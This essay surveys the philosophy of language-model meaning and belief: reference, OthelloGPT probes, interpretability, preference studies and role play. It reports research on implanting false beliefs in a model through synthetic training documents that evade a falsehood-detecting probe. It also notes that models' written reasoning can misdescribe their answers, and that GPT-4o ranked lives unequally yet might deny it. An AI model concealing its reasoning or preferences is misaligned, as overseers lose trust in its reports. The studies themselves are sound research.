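If a chatbot's words are meaningless, it may seem mysterious that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Someone who asks about flying mammals will take "bat" to mean the animal, because only then is the answer relevant and informative. But we also want to call some of a chatbot's statements false. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give the example "Peano taught in Bologna". If the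 name did not refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, or the sentence were not at least about him, the sentence would be false only under readers' interpretations. They worry that this makes readers too responsible for checking machines' claims.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with photocopies. They imagine people who write the same strings as English speakers but mean different things by them. A model trained on these people's text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and write the same answers. So, they argue, the model responds to the statistics of the text and not to its intelligibility. But these people's text is intelligible in their own language, so the example changes only what the text means, not whether anyone could understand it. A photocopier would also make identical copies for both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye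 accept that photocopies usually have meaning.

### Words with a history

A different kind of theory does not require the model to have a concept of what it writes about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads an article consisting of one false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He repeats the claim in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better. Still, Luke has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would lack this history and refer to nobody.

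This is a reply to the argument that a system trained only on form, like the octopus on the cable, cannot refer to anything. The strings in a model's training text have histories that connect them with Peano, whether or not the model has access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the name. They find it plausible that it does, but do not claim to have settled the question. In support, they imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a screen of text. Most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but because Izzy has a human mind, it doesn't show that reference is possible without one.

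Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that membership requires an intention. They cite Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is not referring to the emperor. To refer to the emperor, he would have to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that this might be right, but argue that the intention would have to be simple enough for a small child to have. They leave open whether language models can have it.

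Baggio and Murphy doubt that such a theory applies beyond names, such as "Peano", and words for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of "democracy" does not lead back to an object that someone once named. If a chatbot writes "here", it is unclear which place the word could refer to. They also think that, strictly speaking, it is people rather than words that refer. They suggest saying instead that a chatbot's summary of physics papers is about electrons, because it would be about electrons if a person had written it. We can then call the summary true or false without saying that the chatbot can refer.

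Grindrod applies Millikan's theory of functions to words. People keep using a word because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond to it in a regular way, and producing that response becomes the word's function. A new use of the word has the same function if that function helps explain why the word has appeared again. The function doesn't explain the ants' marks, which match English words by coincidence, and it explains very little about the output of a program that chooses each word based only on the one before it. But a language model has picked up many of the conditions in which people use each word, so the word's function helps explain why the model writes it. Grindrod admits that this explanation, unlike the one for human speech, depends on a statistical analysis of human usage.

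A shared history cannot by itself explain "Marion Starlight", because the name had no history. Millikan's theory may explain it, because it allows new products to get functions from the mechanisms that make them, like the octopus's camouflage on an unfamiliar seabed. People have long made up names on request, so a new name might have the function of standing for whoever the request and the answer pick out. Grindrod does not discuss this case. He suggests, following the philosopher Gareth Evans, that models are only consumers of names, relying on others with more direct access to the things named. Coining a name seems to go beyond consuming one, although a historian today could also give Robespierre a nickname without having met him.

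Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the right theory of human language applies to chatbots unchanged. "Meaning is a low bar", they write, and a chatbot's output can have meaning without intentions or rationality. They point out that even people's words can depart from what they have in mind. For example, if Ana tells a driver to turn left when she is thinking of the street on the right, her word still means left. This is compatible with the judgement about Sita's bat if intentions only select among the meanings an ambiguous word already has. For a chatbot, the surrounding text might determine which meaning applies.

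If words get meaning this easily, a meaningful answer is weak evidence of a mind. Luke's message refers to Peano, although Luke understands almost nothing about him. To find out whether a chatbot understands "Marion Starlight", Ana would have to see what it can do with the name. She might ask whether Marion Starlight could have travelled by train or read Rousseau. A chatbot that answered correctly and explained why would be combining the new name with information about the eighteenth century. Understanding requires this use in inference, which a photocopied biography cannot perform. Fodor and Dretske would still want to know whether some state inside the network stood for Robespierre while the chatbot wrote.

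## A network trained on Othello moves and the evidence from inside

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, but they cannot record everything that happens in Ana's brain when she thinks of Robespierre. This lets them look directly in the network for inner states that stand for things. The best-known early attempt used a network trained on moves from the board game Othello instead of a human language.

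Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves. Players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In the researchers' labelling, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black.

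The network received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no description of the board, the discs or the rules. The researchers trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. They then gave each version the beginnings of new games and checked whether the move it rated most likely was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17 per cent for the championship version, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

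To test whether the network had just memorised games, the researchers trained another one without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it was not looking up stored games the way Block's machine looks up conversations.

### Reading the board

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a layer of its own between the activations and its output and can detect more complicated patterns. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached on any of the network's layers. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

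| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 per cent | 25.4 per cent |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 per cent | 9.4 per cent |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 per cent | 1.7 per cent |

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes another possible explanation for a good result from a nonlinear probe. The activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves. The untrained network is a useful check, because some information about the moves passes through it too, and the probe did badly there.

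Later work made this explanation much less likely. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from about the middle of the network onwards. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so a probe for black discs has to reverse its reading at almost every move. This explains why the original linear probes failed. A probe that only adds up activations could hardly work out the consequences of forty moves, so the network must have done so itself.

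### Changing the board

Even if the activations encode the board, the network might not use that encoding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the network to a crow that hears two players call out their moves through a window but cannot see the board. After many games the crow starts calling out legal moves, and the players find that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches their position. This suggests that the crow relies on the seeds, which one could test by swapping a seed for one of the other kind and listening to what the crow calls next.

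Li and colleagues did the equivalent with the network. Suppose Black has just opened on C5. White can then reply on C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, White could play on B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not on C6. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the changed board, then checked whether the network's predictions changed accordingly. They had to repeat the adjustment in several successive layers, because each layer tended to restore the original colour after a change in the one before.

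They tried this in 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game and 1,000 that could not, like the one with a white disc on D5. They counted as errors the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it included. Without the intervention, the predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors for the possible boards and 2.59 for the impossible ones. After the intervention, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. The success with impossible boards is the stronger evidence, because the network could not have learned a response to any of them as a whole and must have combined what its activations encoded about separate squares.

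### One model or many local rules

The network might keep track of the board with a compact general method or with a large collection of special rules. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found many rules that each concern a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues report that one unit responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses a general method, but their best guess was that it does not.

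Singh and colleagues automated the search for these rules. For 913 of the 2,048 units they examined in the sixth of the network's eight layers, the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board predicted the unit's activity well. They then switched off the units that responded to one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern made it legal, and in 0.76 per cent of cases where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the network's predictions, but the network could usually still find the move another way.

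A network can use local rules and still represent the board. In this network, rules in the earlier layers update the representation, and rules in the sixth and seventh layers use it to find legal moves. Ana might also follow a game in her head by checking one line of discs at a time. The network still has a single record of D5 that affects every move involving D5, unlike the separate replies about Pradeep's name in Block's machine.

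Incoherent predictions would be stronger evidence against a model of the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after each. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games did this but the one trained on championship games did not. The championship network predicted moves after one opening that it rejected after another opening that led to the same position. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Different kinds of players might take different routes to the same position, which could explain why a network trained on expert games treats those routes differently, but not why it produces invalid games.

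More recent results are mostly favourable to the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues added up the probabilities it gave to all illegal moves, rather than checking only whether its top choice was legal. The total rose as the game went on but reached only 7.1 per cent near the end. They could also tell illegal moves from legal ones with linear probes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. So whether such a network has a coherent model seems to depend heavily on its training data, and making legal moves is not enough to show that it has one.

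### What the state on D5 is about

Suppose a probe finds the state that normally accompanies a black disc on D5. Chalmers divides the principles that might give such a state its content into information principles, which concern the state's causes, and use principles, which concern its effects. A probe provides evidence about information, and an intervention provides evidence about use.

On Dretske's strict definition, the state carries the information that D5 is black only if it leaves no chance that D5 is anything else. Even the best probes make some mistakes, so the experiments do not establish this. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that other definitions require only that the state make a black disc more probable, which it clearly does. But the list of moves determines the position, so a state that carries the information that D5 is black also carries the information that the list is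 one of the many that leave D5 black. As with the fly and the small, dark, moving thing, information alone does not determine which is the state's content.

In the random games, nobody placed discs on a board. The program that generated the games presumably kept a record of the position to determine which moves were legal, and a causal theorist could say that the network's state is about that record. In the championship games, people chose their moves while looking at discs, so the network trained on those games has a better causal connection with real boards, although its model of the board is worse.

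On Dretske's later theory and other versions of teleosemantics, an internal state needs a function as well as a correlation to represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can supply the function. Training preserves weights that reduced prediction errors, much as natural selection preserves traits that helped animals survive. Mutations are random, while the training algorithm changes weights in the direction that reduces error, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this matters, since both processes create a difference between working properly and going wrong. They also reject the argument that a network trained to predict words can represent only words. They argue that representing the world may be a good way to predict words.

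On Millikan's theory, then, the state fairly clearly represents that D5 is black. The earlier layers produce the state and the later layers use it to choose a move, and in training their choices were right because D5 really was black in the game. So when Li and colleagues changed the state by hand, they made the network misrepresent the board. On Neander's theory, the content depends on what the earlier layers were selected for responding to. She could say that they responded to the position by responding to moves, just as the frog's eye responds to objects by responding to light. However, the position in a random game is hardly separate from the moves that define it, whereas an object exists separately from the light it reflects.

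An interpretivist would ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of the network's behavior. Anyone who knows the rules can predict that its next move will be legal by supposing that it knows the position and wants to make a legal move. This is far easier than calculating with 25 million weights, so Dennett could credit the network with beliefs about the position before anyone had looked inside. But the prediction is weak, because it doesn't indicate which legal move the network will choose.

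The interpretation is also underdetermined, much as it was with the reshuffled names and predicates. Rotating the Othello board 180 degrees moves D5 to E4 and C5 to F4 but leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. We could therefore reinterpret every state and move as about the opposite square, and the network would be exactly as accurate and rational as before. The state is presumably about D5 in particular because people already used the label "D5" for that square and the network learned from their labels. This is a causal fact, though an interpretivist can count it as evidence, as Davidson would.

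### Chalmers's thought log

These experiments tested for facts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. The interpreter has to work out a system's attitudes from its algorithm, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from the relevant facts about its surroundings. These take the place of Lewis's physical facts about Karl. Chalmers proposes building another system to record the attitudes over time in a thought log. An entry for a chess program might show that it has the goal of winning, is 80 per cent confident of winning if it moves its queen to f8, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

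A log of concepts would not be enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log would also have to distinguish attitudes, since representing that an earthquake happened is different from wanting one. And it would have to be selective, because a system that believes something arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, and leaving out those it merely stores in its weights.

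Chalmers avoids the question of whether machines have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. People who disagree about minds can therefore work on the same project, but a successful log would not settle their disagreement. Building the log would also require a theory of content. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete one, though he hopes work on AI systems will help philosophers develop it.

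Chalmers finds limits in all current methods. A probe has to learn from examples whose truth the researcher already knows, which is easy in Othello but much harder for most of what a chatbot might believe. Each proposition also needs its own probe, so probes cannot reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. One group made some progress by training separate probes for names and countries, and a further probe to detect which name goes with which country. They could then read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers also notes that probes find states resembling beliefs, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals.

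In causal tracing, researchers look for the activations that make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They can then alter the model so that it outputs "Rome", and it even generates advice telling visitors to the tower to fly to Rome. This is evidence about what the model uses, but the change is fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would ordinarily make the connection in both directions.

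Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without first listing the facts to look for. These networks re-describe a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. In a version of the chatbot Claude, one unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, though other bridges could also activate it. When researchers amplified the unit, Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units in that study seemed to be interpretable. Many of the interpretable units may correspond to concepts and some to whole propositions, but there could not be a separate unit for every proposition. Others may correspond to neither. A unit that is active when Claude flatters people need not represent flattery, because someone can flatter without thinking about flattery.

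The notes that many chatbots write before they answer look most like a thought log, since they are already in words, but they can misdescribe what led to the answer and they leave a great deal out. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a newer method, from 2026, in which researchers train one language model to take another's activations as input and answer questions about them. The trained model can answer questions that no one prepared a probe for, which removes one of Chalmers's limits. But someone still has to check whether its answers are true, and most of a model's supposed beliefs have no independent record to check against.

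### Robust representations and uncertain actions

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations of the world. They ask whether a model's states carry information, influence what it does, support reasoning of a familiar kind, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They find good evidence on every point, and not only from Othello. Researchers have read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. Others traced how a version of Claude wrote rhyming verse, and found that it had activated possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end with one.

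This conclusion is about representation, which Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish from belief. A state that represents the position of a city is a belief only if it helps to guide action, together with something like desires. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether a language model's states do this. They allow that a chatbot could have beliefs even though it can only write, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They also take seriously the success of agents that break a programming job into parts, test their work, and change their plans when something fails.

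Their doubts concern where the agents' goals come from and how long they last. A user's instructions supply an agent's goals, and in the systems they describe, each session starts without any memory of the previous one. An agent's behaviour may also result from many separate tendencies left by different stages of training, rather than from a unified set of desires. The point about instructions is the weakest, because an employee can adopt a goal from her employer and still want to achieve it. Engineers can add lasting memory. The possible lack of unified desires is more serious, because interpretivists credit a system with beliefs and desires together, as a package that explains what it does.

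Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for followers of Fodor and Dretske than for interpretivists, because we can examine everything inside a model but have only limited evidence of how it behaves. The Othello network may complicate this view, because we know a great deal about how it represents the board, but it has only one task, so nothing in it seems to vary as desires do.

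### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling an inner state of a language model a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list them as follows:

- Accuracy: the states are true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they fit together, logically and in meaning.
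- Uniformity: the system represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the states help to produce what the system does.

The Othello network trained on random games does well on accuracy, coherence and use, but it covers only one subject, so it can hardly be tested for uniformity. Language models have had difficulty with uniformity. Some researchers trained a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on sentences containing "not". The probe had evidently found something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. Later studies found a direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones more generally, and another that is sensitive to whether a sentence is negative. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers still disagree on whether such models have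 beliefs.

They also doubt that better probes would settle the question. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might instead be detecting which sentences most experts believe, since these are nearly the same as the true ones. The two sets of Othello probes show how much can depend on which concepts researchers look for.

Their main argument is that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. When Ana has a flight to catch, she plans on her train being late, although she thinks it will probably be on time. When she is only meeting a friend for coffee, she plans on it being on time. Her belief about the train is the same in both cases, but what she accepts depends on the stakes. An acceptance can be accurate, fit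 with her other attitudes, occur in any area of life and guide what she does. To tell it from a belief, we have to change the stakes or the evidence and see how she responds. Friedman and Duede argue that the same is true of a language model, and that researchers should therefore begin with its behaviour in many situations and use probes to support those observations.

A defender of inner evidence could reply that researchers can also use a probe in many situations. If a state changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would be a reason to call it a belief, even if nobody had looked at the model's answers. But the researchers would first need to know that they had found the state that matters, and they would normally show this by changing it and seeing the model's behaviour change. Li and colleagues relied on behaviour in this way, because their changes to the network's representation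 of the board were convincing only when its moves changed too.

The Othello network may be a case in which neither kind of evidence could identify the attitude. Suppose Ana and Kurt play Othello on a walk by calling out moves, without a board. Ana keeps track of the position and makes only legal moves, but she only supposes that there is a black disc on D5, because she knows there are no discs. We can tell because she also talks about the weather, watches where she is walking, and would be puzzled if Kurt asked her to hand him the disc. The network only continues lists of moves, so it has no other behaviour that could show whether it believes that D5 is black or only supposes it.

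## A chatbot whose answers change with the question's wording

The Othello network has only one task, but a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, which gives an interpreter far more behaviour to study and far more chances to find contradictions. If interpretivists are right that having beliefs and desires depends on a rational pattern, researchers can look for that pattern by asking a chatbot about the same thing in different ways. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results.

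### Choosing between two states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed each model two at a time. The model had to say which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

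A model's preferences are incoherent if they form a circle, for example if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets formed a circle.

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* should then be:

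Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the bicycle has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, then *z* is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. A single set of utilities and variances fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

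Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and they found some of the values alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny that preference if asked directly. An interpreter who counted both the choices and the denial would find an inconsistency as well as a ranking of lives.

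The format of the test may have produced some of this coherence. Someone who doesn't care whether she gets a parrot or a bicycle still has to pick one if "A" and "B" are the only answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may also answer that it is indifferent. They also put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied only the format, for example by switching whether 1 stood for "very important" or "not at all important". These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

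Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. The researchers also ranked the values by each model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time, and about 0.7 when it could give neutral answers about the values but not in the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in both, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

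"Depends" is a sensible answer when the question is whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and rational people have gaps in their preferences too, so the neutral answers don't show that these models lack values. The rise to 0.7 suggests that the preferences Llama states when it can also answer neutrally are fairly stable, and that forcing it to choose adds many unstable ones. The stable preferences are more than noise, but they fall short of the complete ranking that *Utility Engineering* describes.

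Wording can matter as much as format. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3 per cent of responses to one description of a problem and 68.8 per cent of responses to a logically equivalent one. People's choices also change with wording, so this result doesn't prove that the models had no real preference. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between plans for fighting a disease that would kill 600 people. When one plan was described as certain to save 200, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same plan was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22 per cent preferred it.

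Some of the models' answers shift in the same direction as ours. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a special treat, rather than as something practical. An interpreter can make sense of such shifts, because people who mind losses more than they value equal gains will respond to the word "die", and a treat is a reason to spend more. It is harder to find a reason to change one's opinion when 1 and 4 swap places on the form.

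### Preferences that make no difference to the work

People's desires affect more than their answers to questions about what they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for such effects in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices and again found coherent rankings. The utilities they fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others.

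Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of a number of people of a given nationality. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the promise. If the rankings worked as desires do, the entries written for high-ranked outcomes should have been better. They won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, about what chance would produce.

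The models had room to improve. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the entry won 76.8 per cent of the time. Even calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced entries that won 61.2 per cent of the time. Entries for harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for no cause. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained all the models to avoid, so this effect does not depend on a model's own ranking.

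A conscientious translator does her best whoever benefits, but she still has preferences, which would show up elsewhere, such as in her choice of charity. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had little clear effect on how well they performed tasks. The rankings may therefore be closer to opinions about what is good than to desires. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in games, preferences fitted to models' answers did not reliably predict the outcomes of their moves. The mismatch was most consistent for the money a model won for itself.

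For an interpretivist, this matters more than the framing effects. A desire, together with the same beliefs, is supposed to explain many kinds of behaviour, and a ranking that explains only further rankings has much less predictive power than Ana's desire for coffee.

### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

The case for attributing belief and understanding to a chatbot might be stronger than the case for attributing desire. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

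Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this is strange. An exam can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly. So if someone defines a haiku correctly, we can usually assume she will write one correctly. The assumption fails for a system that can go wrong in ways no person does. Ana would be such a system if she meant quus, which nobody expects, but a chatbot may actually be one.

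The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when writing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

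In another test, a model wrote an example or non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted what it had written about a third of the time. The figure was 2 per cent or less for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering. But o3-mini was no better than average when models had to write new questions, answer them and mark their own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

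Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They judged, based on examples, that anyone who understood the concepts would pass. That is plausible for rhymes but less so for psychology, since plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to notice it in a story. More capable models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the failure rates are probably too high for the chatbots of 2026. Still, a good definition is limited evidence of understanding. On the working account, understanding requires a speaker to use the content of her words, and GPT-4o did not follow its explanation of the rhyme scheme when it wrote the next line.

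### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time, and tested how deeply the model believed them. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. They used three methods: a prompt that argued for the claim, a direct change to the weights like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and further training on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents in which the claim was true.

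The researchers tested whether a claim had spread by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They tested whether the claim was robust by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to compare the implanted claims with things the model had learned normally.

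Directly changing the weights mostly failed even the first test. Prompts changed the model's answers to related questions, but the effect often disappeared under pressure. Training on documents worked best. Models that had learned about hot cakes this way used the temperature in their code, defended it in the debate, and kept to it when the researchers gave them more time to think. For the most plausible claims, such as one about a golfer's decision in 2022, even a probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods often failed to distinguish them from ordinary knowledge.

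The method worked less well for claims that conflict with basic science. The researchers trained one model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when in fact it weakens with the square. The model used the cube to solve physics problems, and the false law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked what was wrong with a text that stated this law, the model could identify the mistake.

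The cake model is the best case here for a belief. The same content explains what the model does when it programs, estimates and argues, which is what interpretivists look for. The gravity model resembles the man in Davidson's example who keeps two conflicting beliefs about his baldness separate. The difference between the two models also suggests that there may be no general answer to whether chatbots have beliefs, because the answer can vary by subject within a single system.

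### One question put five ways

Suppose Ana wants to know whether a chatbot believes that sugar makes children hyperactive. Controlled trials have found no such effect, but many parents think it exists. She brings it up in five separate conversations. The table gives the imagined answers and three ways to interpret each.

| How Ana raises it | The answer | As belief | As role play | As no attitude |
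|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct question | No, trials found no effect | A sincere answer | What a doctor would say | Medical wording leads to medical text |
| The same, with only yes or no allowed | No | A sincere answer | What a doctor would say | "No" is common after such questions |
| Her son ran wild after eating cake, and she asks if it was the sugar | Probably | Politeness towards Ana | What a sympathetic friend would say | Parents' stories lead to parents' theories |
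| She asks for her grandmother's opinion | Yes, and no sweets after five | Obedience to the request | What the grandmother would say | Folk wisdom follows "grandmother" |
| She asks for a plan for a calm birthday party | Serve the cake last, because of the sugar | A lapse | What a party planner would say | Party advice often includes this |

On the first interpretation, the chatbot believes that sugar has no effect. The grandmother's answer doesn't count against this, since Ana asked for it. The other two exceptions each need a separate excuse, and every excuse makes the belief less useful for predicting the chatbot's answers. To see whether the belief predicts anything new, Ana could use Slocum and colleagues' tests. She might argue with the chatbot, or ask it to estimate how much quieter a classroom would get if the school stopped selling sweet drinks. If it defends its first answer and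 expects no change, the belief explains more than the two answers that suggested it.

Role play explains all five answers with one idea. But Ana must be able to predict which character a request will bring out before she reads the answer. If she decides that the character was a sympathetic friend only because the answer was sympathetic, her explanation is no better than saying that the apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground.

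If the chatbot has no attitude, then only the associations of the words matter, and rewording a question should affect the answer even when the meaning stays the same. Ana could put the direct question in fifty different ways, writing "kids" for "children" or "sucrose" for "sugar". If she got the same answer every time, this interpretation would have failed to predict a result that the others predict easily. If the answers varied, she would have no reason to think that the chatbot had a belief about sugar or was playing a consistent doctor.

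### What the beliefs would belong to

The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argued in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that we should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role play. In one of their examples, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot that is supposed to have thought of an object. The user gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a mouse. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. It was playing the part of someone with an object in mind, without ever having chosen one. In the same way, GPT-4 may never have settled who "Marion Starlight" was. On this account, the network keeps many possible characters available, and each new line of the conversation narrows them down.

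*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly compares a language model to an accomplished actor who can play an autocrat, a gangster or a charlatan. The comparison is incomplete because an actor also has beliefs of her own. Shanahan and his co-authors do not think a chatbot has an authentic voice behind its characters.

We may not be able to tell from prediction alone whether a character, as well as the player, has beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two friends, Callum and Roberta, who play Cadenza and the Queen in a role-playing game. We can predict the game by crediting the two players with beliefs about the story and a wish to keep it going. We can predict it equally well by also crediting the two characters with minds. We prefer the first description for people because we know on other grounds that the players exist and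 have minds, but we are less sure who the player is when we talk to a chatbot.

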